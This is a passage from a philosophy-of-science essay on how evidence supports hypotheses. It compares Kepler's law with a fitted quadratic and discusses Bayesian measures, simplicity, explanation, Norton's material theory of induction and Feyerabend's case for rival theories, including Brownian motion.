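Bayesians answer that the conjunction gains less support than the law does, but whether this is true depends on how we measure the gain. We can subtract the prior from the posterior, divide the posterior by the prior, or use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

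| Measure of support | Kepler's law | Kepler's law and the claim about Sirius |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior minus prior | 0.49 | 0.00049 |
| Posterior divided by prior | 50 | 50 |
| Likelihood ratio | 99 | 50 |

Dividing the posterior by the prior gives Kepler's law the same degree of confirmation with or without the added claim, which is one reason to prefer another measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports something like a consensus against this measure on wider grounds, but no agreement on which of the others is best. James Hawthorne and Branden Fitelson showed that the added claim need not be independent of everything, as long as, given Kepler's law, it makes no difference to the probability of the evidence.

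The encyclopedia aptly calls this strategy "damage control", since the conjunction is still confirmed. Schurz objects that such support is not genuine. Observing the three planets leaves the probability of the claim about Sirius at 0.001, so the conjunction's whole gain in probability comes from Kepler's law. On Schurz's view, evidence genuinely confirms a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of the parts that go beyond the evidence. This criterion seems closer to what people want to know when they ask whether a theory has support. It can also detect when support for the quadratic is not genuine, which the deductive tests miss because the quadratic has no idle part. When the other possibilities gave Jupiter a one per cent chance of a period near 13.7 years, the quadratic's prediction did not become more probable, so its support was not genuine. The prediction did become more probable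 when they gave that period a 0.1 per cent chance.

Popper and David Miller made a similar objection to all probabilistic support. Kepler's law, h, is equivalent to the conjunction of "h or e" and "h or not e", where e is the evidence. The evidence entails the first half, so they took the second to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. But learning e lowers the probability of the second half whenever e leaves h uncertain. In the planet example, that probability falls from 0.99 to 0.50. They concluded that induction never raises the probability of h. Jeffrey replied that "h or not e" is a consequence of the law but not a part of it in any useful sense. The part that goes beyond the evidence is the claim that Kepler's formula holds for planets other than Venus, the Earth and Mars, and evidence can raise the probability of that claim.

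### Where the priors come from

Some philosophers and statisticians, called likelihoodists, avoid priors and compare only likelihoods. On their view, evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the degree that the evidence is more probable under the first. When both hypotheses entail the evidence, the likelihoods are equal, so the evidence favours neither. If we still judge Kepler's law and the quadratic differently after seeing such evidence, the difference must come from the priors.

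Most people today have a low prior for the quadratic because they already know about Jupiter or Newton's theory, so that prior is itself the result of earlier evidence. But that evidence must have updated a still earlier prior, and Norton's criticisms concern the start of this chain.

Subjective Bayesians hold that any initial probabilities are permissible if they obey the laws of probability, because evidence will eventually bring people's opinions together. Someone who began by thinking the quadratic a thousand times more probable than Kepler's law would think it a thousand times less probable after the report on Jupiter. Earman and Salmon mention theorems under which opinions merge in a wide range of cases. Norton replies that the theorems concern the long run. At any actual moment our probabilities are an unknown mixture of evidence and initial opinion, and someone can choose priors that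 make a hypothesis as probable or improbable as they like, however much evidence has come in. By the equal-factor result, even in the long run people come to agree only about hypotheses that predict different evidence. Norton mentions the creationist claim that the world began in 4004 BC complete with a fossil record that looks far older, and no fossil will ever change the ratio of that claim's probability to the probability of an ancient Earth.

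Objective Bayesians look for a single correct set of starting probabilities. The traditional rule, the principle of indifference, gives equal probabilities to possibilities between which we have no reason to choose. But the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as when Carnap could give equal weight either to eight cases or to four totals. Norton's example, from Richard von Mises, is a glass of wine and water that holds between half as much wine as water and twice as much. If we divide the ratio of wine to water into three equal intervals, from 1/2 to 1, from 1 to 1½ and from 1½ to 2, the chance that there is more water than wine is 1/3. If we divide the ratio of water to wine in the same way, the chance is 2/3.

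Norton concludes that no probability can represent complete ignorance. If we know nothing about whether there is life around Sirius, assigning a low probability to life means assigning a high probability to no life, which is a strong opinion. Some Bayesians reply by representing ignorance with a set of probabilities instead of one. Norton considers this a complicated imitation of something that is not a probability. The objection matters less when comparing formulas for the planets, because few people who do so are completely ignorant. They know, for example, that periods are positive and that planets farther out take longer to orbit.

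Another criticism concerns hypotheses contrived to fit. In the late nineteenth century physicists tried and failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. One explanation is that there is no ether. Another is that there is an ether and the Earth happened to be at rest in it during every experiment. Both entail the results, so the results raise the probability of both by the same factor, although the second seems to deserve no increase. Bayesians can give the second a low prior probability, but Norton thinks this requires "a curious prescience", since we would have to choose the prior before knowing how large an increase it must cancel.

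Suppose the ether has a prior probability of 0.9 and, if it exists, the Earth has one chance in a hundred of being at rest in it during any one experiment. For three independent experiments, the prior probability that there is an ether and the Earth was at rest each time is 0.9 × 0.000001. The hypothesis that there is no ether has a prior of 0.1, which makes it about a hundred thousand times more probable. The contrived hypothesis has a low prior because it includes three coincidences, so it needs no extra penalty for being contrived.

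A similar argument works for the planets. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.1 to periods following a power law, T = aⁿ, and 0.1 to their following a quadratic, with ten equally probable values for each adjustable number. A power law has one such number, so Kepler's version, with n = 1.5, gets 0.1/10 = 0.01. A quadratic has three, so the version that fits Venus, the Earth and Mars gets 0.1/1000 = 0.0001. These are the example's starting priors, which come from treating the two families alike. The observed periods then raise the power laws as a group from 0.1 to 0.50 and lower the quadratics as a group from 0.1 to 0.005, because they rule out 999 quadratics out of a thousand.

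The argument still depends on choices that the observations do not settle. The choice of ten values is arbitrary, and Norton points out that we cannot spread probability evenly over an infinite range of coefficients, since the total would be either zero or infinite. Harold Jeffreys proposed a fixed formula that gives simpler equations higher priors by adding up features such as their coefficients, but Norton notes that it covers only certain differential equations. The choice of families matters most. Someone who began with the family T = (−0.127 + 0.763a + 0.364a²)ⁿ, and gave it a prior of 0.1 split among ten possible values of n, would give the quadratic the same prior as Kepler's law without violating the laws of probability.

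## Further requirements: exclusion, simplicity, explanation, history and local facts

Probabilities distinguish Kepler's law from the quadratic only if we choose priors that favour the law, and the probability calculus allows other choices. An older strategy adds a requirement beyond fit, without using probabilities. Norton groups these proposals by whether they require the evidence to rule out the alternatives, or the hypothesis to be simple, to explain the evidence or to have a suitable history. His own proposal relies on particular facts instead of general requirements.

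### Ruling out the alternatives

An exclusion requirement has two parts. The hypothesis must entail the evidence, and the evidence must be unlikely to have occurred if the hypothesis were false. Randomized trials meet the second part because researchers randomly choose who gets a drug, so a large difference between the groups would be improbable if the drug did nothing. Norton names the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account as a thorough version of the idea. In her account, data support a hypothesis if the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one it would very probably have failed if it were false.

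Whether the quadratic meets the requirement depends on what we think would be true if it were false. If the only alternatives are quadratics with other coefficients, it meets the requirement easily, because nearly all of them give Venus, the Earth and Mars different periods. If Kepler's law is among the alternatives, the quadratic fails, because Kepler's law gives the same three periods. By the same reasoning, Kepler's law fails if the quadratic is a serious alternative. The three periods therefore support neither formula unless we have some other reason to dismiss its rival.

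With the sealed wheel, the conservation of energy provides that reason. If the wheel doesn't create energy, a hidden power source would still produce all thirty notebook entries, so the entries don't support the claim that the wheel creates energy. They do support the claim that there is a hidden source, because given the conservation of energy and enough friction, a wheel without one would have stopped during the month, and the notebook would have recorded it. Someone who doubts the law can't argue this way, so for them the notebook supports neither claim.

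So exclusion works against every law-violating hypothesis when the law fits the same observations, provided we count the law as a live alternative. Its weakness is that the phrase "if the hypothesis were false" covers possibilities nobody has listed.

The strictest version avoids that phrase by requiring that the evidence and accepted assumptions together entail the hypothesis. Suppose we already accept that the period varies as some power of the orbit size, T = aⁿ. The figures for Mars then entail that n is 1.500, to three decimal places. Norton points out that Newton argued this way repeatedly in the *Principia*, and that the deduction itself adds no inductive risk, because we took the risk when we accepted the assumption. Here nearly all the risk lies in accepting that periods follow a power law.

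An argument by the physicist Jean Perrin suggests how to reduce that risk. Early in the twentieth century, Perrin compared about a dozen independent ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and found that their results agreed. This agreement would be extraordinary if matter were not made of atoms and molecules. Norton accepts that the argument is powerful but notes that it draws on "quite vivid intuitions concerning quite vague counterfactual possibilities", since nobody can say in detail what a world without atoms would be like.

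We can make a small version of Perrin's argument with the planets. Each planet except the Earth gives its own value for n. Venus gives 1.499, and Mars, Jupiter and Neptune each give 1.500. If periods did not follow a power law, there would be no reason for these values to agree. For the quadratic, we can calculate r from Venus, the Earth and one other planet. The result is 0.364 with Mars, 0.267 with Jupiter and 0.145 with Neptune. We need Jupiter or Neptune for this comparison, because Venus, the Earth and Mars give only one value for r.

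### The simplest curve

In curve fitting, a simplicity requirement is roughly a rule to choose the curve with the fewest adjustable constants among those that fit the data tolerably well, even if a more complicated curve fits better. Scientists have good reason to follow this rule because data contain errors, and each extra constant helps a curve fit the errors as well as the pattern. The rule excludes the polynomial with eight coefficients that fits the planetary data more closely than Kepler's law. It also seems to exclude the quadratic, which has three adjustable constants.

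However, the verdict depends on which curves we consider and in what order. A common procedure tries a straight line, then a quadratic, then a cubic, and stops when the fit is good enough. A straight line through Venus and the Earth gives Mars a period of 1.73 years instead of 1.88, so the procedure moves on to the quadratic, finds a perfect fit and stops. It would never have reached Kepler's formula, which is not a polynomial in a. If we write x for a − 1, Kepler's formula becomes an endless series for orbits up to twice the Earth's:

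1 + 1.5x + 0.375x² − 0.0625x³ + …

The quadratic becomes 1 + 1.491x + 0.364x², which nearly matches the first three terms of that series. This is why the two formulas are so close between Venus and Mars. But if we plot the logarithm of the period against the logarithm of the orbit size, Kepler's law becomes a straight line, which is the first curve on the list, and the quadratic is not on the list.

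Norton makes the same point in the 2024 book *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, using the line y = x. If we replace x with a variable z whose sine is x, the line becomes y = sin z, which no finite polynomial matches. The data have not changed, so the rule "choose the simplest" has no definite meaning until something determines which variables to use.

Simplicity is even less help with the wheel. The traditional principle, Ockham's razor, is that we shouldn't multiply entities beyond necessity. A hidden battery is an extra entity, and a wheel that creates energy does without one, so on a naive count the law-violating hypothesis is simpler. An exception to the conservation of energy is surely a far worse complication than a battery, but the principle gives no way to compare them. Norton finds the same problem in established physics. A theory in which charged bodies attract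 each other directly needs only the charges, while a theory with an electric field adds the field. But in the field theory the force on a given body comes from one thing, the field around it, while in the other theory it comes from every charge in the universe.

Nature is also not reliably simple. Greek philosophers recognized four elements and later alchemists three, but chemistry got properly under way only when Lavoisier listed thirty-three. We now know of more than ninety, and carbon alone has three naturally occurring isotopes. The standard model of particle physics has nineteen independent constants. Kepler's law of planetary motion is false if taken as exact, though it is simpler than Newton's correction, which requires every planet's mass.

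Scientists nevertheless appeal to simplicity all the time, often successfully. Norton argues that the appeal stands in for background facts that would take longer to state. In the nineteenth century, astronomers who found a new comet first fitted a parabola to its path. If the parabola fitted badly, they tried an ellipse, and then a hyperbola. They didn't start with a straight line, which is simpler than any of these, because Newton's theory implies that comets follow conic sections. They started with a parabola because they knew that most comets have very elongated orbits, for which it is a good first guess. They tried the ellipse next because a comet on an ellipse returns, so we are more likely to see it than one on a hyperbola.

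The standard curves for tides are sums of regular waves, each with an identified physical cause. The largest comes from the bulge of water that the Moon raises, and the next from the smaller bulge that the Sun raises. William Thomson, who introduced the method, used twenty-three waves. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration uses a standard set of thirty-seven, and some difficult harbours need over a hundred. These curves are not simple, and a program that penalized every added constant might well reject them, but tide predictors use them because they know what causes the tides.

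Copernicus also appealed to simplicity and harmony, comparing the Earth-centred astronomers' system to a monster assembled from the limbs of different bodies. But a spinning Earth that speeds through space is hardly a simple idea, and it took more than a century of work on dynamics to explain why nobody feels the motion. Norton thinks the real advantage of Copernicus's system is that, once we assume the Earth moves, the planets' apparent motions fix the relative sizes of their orbits. Ptolemy's astronomers had to stipulate those sizes separately. This is the kind of advantage that counts under the exclusion requirement, because the observations leave astronomers fewer choices.

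### The best explanation

Inference to the best explanation requires a hypothesis to explain the evidence better than its rivals do. Norton's example is the faint radiation that fills the sky at about three degrees above absolute zero. The big bang theory explains it neatly, and we would prefer that theory to one that could account for the radiation only by contrivance.

To apply this requirement to the quadratic, we need to know what counts as explaining. On one view, we explain a fact by deriving it from a general statement. Kepler's law and the quadratic both do this for the three periods, so on this view the requirement demands nothing beyond fitting the data. On a second view, we explain a fact by giving its cause. Neither formula includes a cause. Newton's theory supplies one for Kepler's law, a force towards the Sun that weakens with the square of the distance. But somebody could supply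 one for the quadratic too. For circular orbits, the acceleration towards the Sun is 4π²a/T², and substituting the quadratic for T gives a force that is close to Newton's between Venus and Mars, weakens roughly with the cube of the distance far out, and becomes infinite at an orbit size of about 0.155. This force is implausible, but it would cause exactly the three observed periods. We reject it because of what we know about gravity elsewhere.

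Norton's telepathy example shows how far such judgments depend on prior beliefs. If an experiment on telepathy seems to succeed, a parapsychologist will think telepathy explains the result best, while Norton, a self-described hard-boiled sceptic, will think an unnoticed mistake in the procedure does. They have the same result and may even agree about what makes an explanation good, but they disagree about what sorts of things happen. Similarly, an inventor who believes in perpetual motion will think the wheel's power to create energy explains the notebook best, while a physicist will think a battery does.

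In the 2024 book, Norton doubts that explanation itself contributes anything to successful inferences of this kind. On his account, they succeed because the alternatives either conflict with the evidence or take on "undischarged evidential debts", meaning that they rely on unsupported claims. Both hypotheses about the wheel start with an unsupported claim. The hidden-source hypothesis requires a battery, which we could find by opening the box. The energy-creating hypothesis requires an exception to a law that has held in every other process anyone has measured. On this account, explanation counts against the law-violating hypothesis only because we compare these unsupported claims, and we need the law to compare them.

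### Made to fit

Norton groups together accounts in which it matters how someone arrived at a hypothesis. We accept an experienced doctor's diagnosis even if we cannot reproduce the reasoning, because we trust the method behind it. We distrust ad hoc hypotheses because people make them up to fit the evidence. The philosopher Imre Lakatos applied the idea to whole research programmes. A programme is progressive if it keeps producing successful new predictions, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it after the results are in.

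The most literal version is temporal novelty, which counts evidence only if people learn of it after the hypothesis is proposed. Votsis (2014) explains in *Objectivity in Confirmation* that this rule is appealing because nobody can tailor a hypothesis to unknown facts. But it also excludes the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity, because astronomers knew about the anomaly long before the theory was proposed.

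Use-novelty is more lenient. It disqualifies only the evidence used to construct the hypothesis. John Worrall's version, as Votsis sets it out, concerns general claims with adjustable constants. If we use an observation to fix a constant, the observation supports the resulting specific claim only if we already accept the general one. If the specific claim then entails a second observation that we did not use, that observation supports the specific claim unconditionally and also supports the general one. For example, the wave theory of light does not give the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate the wavelength from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits, and then test the theory by using that wavelength to predict the pattern for one slit and checking the result.

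Under this rule, the three periods are enough to distinguish our two formulas. The general claim behind the quadratic is that periods are some quadratic function of orbit size. Fixing its three constants takes all three planets, so none is left to support the claim. Kepler's law rests on the general claim that periods vary as some power of orbit size. Mars fixes the power, the Earth fits whatever the power is, and Venus is left as a test, which the law passes. Of the requirements considered so far, only this one would let someone who has never heard of Kepler choose clearly between the formulas using just the three planets.

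But the quadratic can still gain support from new data. Suppose that, after its coefficients are fixed, an astronomer finds a new planet between Venus and Mars and times its orbit to the nearest week. The two formulas differ there by less than a day, so the result supports the quadratic unconditionally, as would any number of further planets in that range. With the wheel, use-novelty fails almost at once. Someone who decides on the first day that the wheel creates energy, and predicts each day that it will still be turning the next, makes twenty-nine successful predictions in a month without adjusting anything.

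Worrall's example of a theory made to fit is Immanuel Velikovsky's. Velikovsky held that Venus began as a comet thrown out by Jupiter, which caused catastrophes all over the Earth as it passed. When some cultures turned out to have no records of the catastrophes, he proposed that they had been too traumatized to write anything down. Worrall's rule seems about right in implying that the missing records support the amended theory only for people who already accept Velikovsky's general story.

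The main objection is that evidence either supports a hypothesis or does not, however anyone arrived at the hypothesis. Votsis imagines two scientists with the same data and the same final theory. One uses the first half of the data to fix the constant and the second half as a test, and the other does the reverse. In our example, one fixes the power from Mars and tests it on Venus, and the other fixes it from Venus and tests it on Mars. Under Worrall's rule, only Venus gives unconditional support for the first scientist, and only Mars does for the second. Worrall replies that this hardly matters, since each scientist ends up with one unit of real support. Votsis answers that the verdicts still conflict, although Worrall wants the same evidence always to give the same theory the same support.

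It seems Worrall could drop the history and keep the count. With two informative planets and one constant to fix, one planet's worth of evidence is left over, whoever does the fitting. We can work this out from the formula and the data. History matters mostly when we can't, as when someone hands us a formula that fits and we want to know how many constants they could adjust. The count still depends on the general claim we start from. As with the priors, a person could start from a family built around the quadratic, with a single power as its only constant, and the quadratic would then earn as much support as Kepler's law. We would suspect that the person had looked at the three planets before choosing the family, which is again a question about history.

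Mayo offers a different counterexample. A teacher averages the test scores of everyone in a logic class and gets 1121. The teacher used all the data to construct this hypothesis, and the data support it as well as data can. Worrall says that this is not a real test, because no outcome could have refuted the result. Votsis points out that if someone had guessed 1121 beforehand, we would have checked the guess with the same calculation. Votsis is right that the scores support the average. But the average, like the claim that all known planets orbit from west to east, only summarizes cases already examined, so the example doesn't show that fitted data support claims about new cases.

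Votsis would penalize bad hypotheses themselves rather than the way they are made. Votsis calls a hypothesis monstrous, after Frankenstein's monster, if some of its parts are disjointed, meaning that neither they nor their relevant consequences affect one another's probability. Kepler's law joined to the claim that seven unseen planets orbit Sirius is monstrous. The quadratic apparently is not, since the same three coefficients produce all its predictions, and neither is the bare claim that the wheel creates energy. Votsis also accepts that even monstrous hypotheses, including creationism and Ptolemy's astronomy, gain some support from their true consequences. So this approach does little to penalize hypotheses for violating known laws.

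### Bismuth and wax

Every requirement so far has depended on facts about planets, comets or energy. Norton concludes that the facts, rather than the requirements, justify our inferences. His material theory of induction, proposed in 2003, holds that there are no universal rules of inductive inference, and that facts about a particular subject justify inferences only within that subject.

Norton's standard example concerns melting points. A chemist melts a few samples of the element bismuth, finds that each melts at 271 °C, and concludes that all bismuth does. Another chemist finds that a few samples of wax all melt at the same temperature, but should not conclude that all wax melts at that temperature. The two inferences have the same form, but chemical elements are generally uniform in such properties, whereas waxes are varying mixtures of hydrocarbons. The inference about bismuth is still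 inductive because elements are only generally uniform. Some, such as carbon and sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points, and a chemist who believed that bismuth was one of these could not conclude that all bismuth melts at 271 °C.

Norton also argues more generally that an inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises, so any rule of induction would regularly fail in some possible circumstances. Using the rule is reasonable only if we are not in such circumstances, and whether we are is a question of fact. "Winters have been snowy, so they will go on being snowy" is a good inference in a stable climate but a bad one in a warming climate. John Stuart Mill hoped that one very general fact, the uniformity of nature, could justify all inductive inferences. But nature is uniform only in some respects, and saying which ones requires particular facts.

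In the hypothetico-deductive definition, a hypothesis can't gain support if it contradicts a law in the background knowledge. In the material theory, the law also determines which inferences we may make. Newton's theory, together with the fact that the Sun is vastly heavier than any planet, implies that T²/a³ is very nearly the same for every planet. We can therefore generalize from one planet to the others, as we can with samples of bismuth. The Earth's figures alone are enough to fix the ratio at 1, and Kepler's formula follows for the rest. Nothing justifies inferring the quadratic from three planets, and it would make the ratio 1.33 for Jupiter. Idle additions, such as a claim about the number of planets around Sirius, also gain no support under the material theory, because no fact connects that number with the period of Mars.

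In *The Problem of Induction*, a draft chapter for the 2024 book, Norton (2020) applies the theory to perpetual motion and says that our certainty that no such machine is possible rests on the conservation of energy. For the sealed wheel, the same law justifies inferring a hidden energy source from a month of turning. On this theory, as long as the law is true, the notebook doesn't support the law-violating hypothesis, however many entries it has.

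In *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, McCaskey (2020) broadly agrees with Norton but doubts some of the details. McCaskey points out that material theories were the normal view until the nineteenth century, when Richard Whately and then Mill recast induction as a kind of syllogism with an unstated premise about uniformity. McCaskey also sees a hint of self-refutation in a universal claim that there are no universal rules. Norton can fairly reply that the claim is about rules and is not itself a rule for drawing inferences.

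McCaskey's other worry is harder to dismiss. If inductions in different subjects have only their uncertainty in common, it is unclear why we should treat them as one kind of reasoning. Norton's favourite historical case illustrates the difficulty. Marie Curie had prepared only a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride when she described the form its crystals take. Norton says the crystallographic principle that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form justified her inference. McCaskey replies that if the principle had no exceptions, Curie's reasoning would have been a deduction, so she could not have known which kind of reasoning she was using without first checking for exceptions.

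### What licenses the licence?

The facts that license inductions need support too, and that support is inductive. Critics have argued that this brings back the traditional problem of induction, which David Hume made famous. Any attempt to justify a rule of induction either uses the rule itself, which is circular, or uses another rule, which then needs its own justification. Circular justifications are worthless because bad rules can have them too. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a crystal gazer who, when asked whether crystal gazing will work, looks into the crystal and reports that it will. Igor Douven describes a community that always infers to the worst explanation. Its theories keep failing, and it concludes that its method is reliable because that is the worst explanation of the failures.

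Norton says that this problem cannot arise where there are no universal rules to justify. The material theory still has a regress, but Norton considers it harmless because it consists of ordinary science. We trust the conservation of energy because of evidence like that in Hermann Helmholtz's popular lecture in Karlsruhe in the winter of 1862–63, which covered falling weights and water mills, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents. In each case, the capacity for work that one process lost turned up in another. That evidence relied in turn on other results, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces, and we don't have to justify induction in general at any step.

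Worrall objected that the chain has to stop somewhere, and that if it stops at particular observations we still need a first step from particular to general. Thomas Kelly's version of the objection is that the first induction would need a licensing fact, and none would be available before anyone had inductive knowledge. Norton now concedes that his 2003 paper did not answer this well enough. Since 2014 he has answered that scientists may adopt a licensing fact as a provisional hypothesis, use it, and look for support for it later. If they find none, they must give up the inference.

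This plausibly describes Kepler's position in 1619. He could suppose that one simple relation holds for all planets, infer the law and then look for support, which later came from Jupiter's moons and Newton's theory. But someone else could suppose that periods are a quadratic function of orbit size and infer the quadratic from the same three planets. Until Jupiter is taken into account, both suppositions provisionally license their inferences equally well. The theory gives no reason to try one before the other, and neither inference is supported under it until later evidence comes in.

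Jupiter's orbit removes the justification for the quadratic, but not for a formula that adds to Kepler's a term equal to zero at every measured orbit. When people say that evidence always leaves several theories standing, Norton replies that theories with exactly the same observable consequences may be one theory in different words. That reply does not help here, because Kepler's formula and the modified one disagree about planets that astronomers have yet to find. Norton could say instead that new measurements will settle such disagreements. They can settle each one, but another formula of the same kind is then available. The objection to all such formulas is that no known fact gives any special role to the distances at which planets happen to be. This seems right, but it assumes that we already know a good deal about planets.

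Norton also admits that the lines of support in a mature science run in circles. Since Einstein showed that mass and energy are equivalent, chemists' evidence for the conservation of mass supports the conservation of energy, and vice versa. Norton argues that a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided, and that anyone who objects to a circle should show that it does one or the other. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn have argued that the licensing facts must become more general as we trace them back. Norton replies that they don't, since the support for the conservation of energy includes Joule's measurements of heat, which are far more specific than the law.

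Richard Dawid has attacked the theory with a different kind of case, in which the known laws don't settle what will happen. Norton had described an imaginary frictionless dome, shaped so that Newton's laws allow a particle placed at the top either to stay there for ever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction. The laws assign no probabilities to these outcomes. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, a defence of Norton, presents Dawid's objection with larger numbers. Suppose that in 20,000 trials the particle always waits 16.8 seconds and then slides. Surely we should expect the same next time, but Newton's laws are the only relevant background, and they don't justify that expectation.

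Norton gives two answers. We might take the regularity as a sign that our physics is incomplete, in which case new physics would supply the licence. Or we might be certain that our physics is complete, in which case we should expect nothing, just as a gambler who is sure that a roulette wheel is fair should expect nothing after 20,000 blacks in a row. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* finds the first answer unsatisfactory, because the dome model makes the regular pattern no less likely than an irregular one, so the pattern is no evidence against the model. The second answer is hard to believe. The gambler can ignore the run because spins of a fair wheel are independent, but the laws of the dome imply nothing about independence. Most people would bet on 16.8 seconds, and the article looks for a way Norton could agree with them.

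For Norton, an inference is good if a fact about the subject licenses it, whether or not the person making it knows this, and bad if no fact does, however firmly the person believes otherwise. In practice, people have to go by their best judgment of the facts. On Norton's view, an astronomer in 1500 who took it as settled that the Earth stands still, and reasoned carefully from there, was reasoning badly and had no way of telling.

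## When the law should give way

Some of the best scientific theories contradicted laws that were well established at the time. Newton's theory of gravitation contradicts the exact forms of Kepler's and Galileo's laws, and Feyerabend, in *Against Method*, adds that the wave theory of light contradicts the older optics of straight rays. A policy of rejecting every hypothesis that disagrees with an accepted theory would have excluded these theories. Feyerabend calls this policy the consistency condition, but Hempel uses that name for a different condition, so "agreement with accepted theory" is a clearer label.

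### The older theory and the better one

Feyerabend considers an accepted theory that agrees, within some margin of error, with every observation so far. Such a theory always has rivals that differ from it only in cases nobody has observed, or by less than the margin, so the observations give no reason to reject them. Anyone who rejects them for contradicting the accepted theory relies on the untested part of that theory. The accepted theory's only advantage over these rivals is that scientists thought of it first. If they had thought of a rival first, the same policy would have excluded the theory they now accept. Feyerabend concludes that the policy "preserves the older theory, and not the better theory".

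Astronomers who knew only Venus, the Earth and Mars, and who had learned the quadratic at school, would have to reject Kepler's formula because it contradicts the quadratic. They would have to do so even though Kepler's formula fits the three periods just as well.

Feyerabend's 1962 essay *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* had already answered the objection that a new theory should agree with the accepted one throughout, because the accepted theory has succeeded wherever anyone has tested it and so is probably right about the rest. If success in the tested cases supports the untested part of the accepted theory, it supports the untested part of the rival equally, because the rival has had the same successes. Feyerabend thought that Hempel's condition also protected older theories, but the condition itself favours neither rival. It protects the older theory only if we count the evidence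 for that theory first.

Feyerabend's answer assumes that the rival shares all the accepted theory's successes. The quadratic stops sharing them once somebody times Jupiter's orbit. "This wheel creates energy" never shared them, because it implies nothing about steam engines or falling weights. But "energy is conserved everywhere except in this wheel" shares every success of the law. We can object that no known fact sets this wheel apart from others, though Feyerabend could reply that this only appeals to further accepted theory. So the argument so far seems sound, but it gives nobody a reason to spend time on such a rival.

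Feyerabend grants this and states the opposing case himself. A rival that fits no better than the accepted theory brings no gain, and adopting it means new textbooks and new ways of calculating. On this view, scientists should look for new facts instead, since only facts can reveal where the accepted theory goes wrong. Feyerabend replies that this advice assumes they can find the relevant facts without considering rivals. He calls this assumption the autonomy principle and argues that it is false. If scientists can find some refuting facts only with the help of a rival, excluding rivals protects the accepted theory from refutation.

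### Brownian motion

His main example is Brownian motion, named after the botanist Robert Brown, who found in the 1820s that tiny particles in drops of water never stopped moving. The second law of thermodynamics, in its original form, implies that nothing can keep taking heat from surroundings at a uniform temperature and turning it into work. A device that did so would be a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. Unlike the energy-creating wheel, it would not violate the conservation of energy, since the heat supplies the work. A Brownian particle does the same on a tiny scale, because it keeps picking up energy of motion from the water around it.

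To prove this directly, an experimenter would have to follow the particle's exact path, work out how much energy it gained and used up against the water's resistance, and show that the water lost the same amount of heat. Feyerabend says that neither measurement is possible. At room temperature the particle's average kinetic energy is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Removing that much heat from a cubic millimetre of water would cool it by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of a degree. The path is just as hard to follow. In 1900 F. M. Exner reported that the particles moved far too slowly for collisions with molecules to be the cause. Einstein later explained the discrepancy. A particle changes direction so often that dividing the distance between two sightings by the time between them gives a speed the particle never had.

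In 1905 Einstein used the kinetic theory, which holds that heat is the motion of molecules, to calculate a measurable quantity, the distance a particle drifts in a given time. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at 17 °C, should typically drift about six thousandths of a millimetre in any one direction in a minute. The distance grows with the square root of the time, so in four minutes it should drift only twice as far. Jean Perrin confirmed Einstein's predictions between 1908 and 1911. Physicists afterwards restricted the original second law to systems large enough that such fluctuations don't matter.

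### Did physicists need the rival?

Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, argued that nobody needs a rival theory to justify descriptions of Brownian motion that directly refute thermodynamics, and that nobody at the time thought otherwise. The evidence in dispute is a set of experiments that Louis Georges Gouy published from 1888. Gouy ruled out one outside cause of the motion after another and concluded, seventeen years before Einstein's paper, that the motion contradicted the second law of thermodynamics.

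Couvalis defended Feyerabend in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988), arguing that the motion could still have come from an energy source unknown to Gouy. Physicists did not discover X-rays, for example, until 1895. Sirtes and Oberheim add in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies* that Gouy already believed in atoms and persuaded mainly others who did. In a 1904 lecture on Gouy's results and other topics, the mathematician Henri Poincaré said that nothing yet proved that the old principles would fail.

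Feyerabend and Laymon disagree partly about what it means to find a refuting fact, but their positions are closer than they first appear. Gouy's experiments were enough to make a physicist suspect the second law, but not enough to settle the matter. Feyerabend claims to know only that a direct proof was impossible. He writes that we do not know whether physicists without the kinetic theory would have seen that Brownian motion mattered to the second law, though he guesses that they would have treated it as an oddity. Laymon allows that a successful rival theory supports the descriptions on which the refutation depends.

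Gillies (2023), in *Feyerabend's Criticisms of Kuhn*, accepts the history but draws a different lesson. Physicists developed the kinetic theory to explain thermodynamics more deeply, not to overthrow it, and the correction to the second law was a by-product. Gillies therefore takes the example to support looking for deeper explanations, not inventing rivals for their own sake. Gillies also describes two attempts to amend Newton's law of gravitation. In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut calculated that the Moon's orbit turns twice as fast as Newton's theory implies, and proposed an extra force that weakens with the fourth power of the distance, but he had made a mathematical mistake. In 1770 Leonhard Euler won a prize for an essay arguing that Newton's forces could not explain a slow change in the Moon's speed, but in 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace offered an explanation that used only those forces. Gillies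 thinks it reasonable to keep a very well confirmed theory, because it is hard to find a better one, but wants the scientific community to tolerate some dissenters.

This sensible compromise works because considering a hypothesis is different from believing it. An astronomer can calculate what a law-violating hypothesis implies and look for the result while giving the hypothesis one chance in a thousand of being true. Feyerabend's argument is mostly about which hypotheses to work on, while the clause in the hypothetico-deductive definition that excludes hypotheses contradicting background knowledge is about which ones have support. They conflict only if people refuse to work on hypotheses that lack support or give them a prior probability of zero.

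Brownian motion also gives little support to rivals in general, because the kinetic theory helped by letting Einstein derive a measurable distance from it. In 1962 Feyerabend asked for rivals that agreed with the known facts, but *Against Method* drops this requirement and recommends using even the creation story in Genesis to test the theory of evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* dates the change to December 1967, when Feyerabend broke with Popper's school and decided that every rule of method has only limited validity. He also warned readers that the arguments in *Against Method* did not express any "deep convictions" of his.

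### Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds

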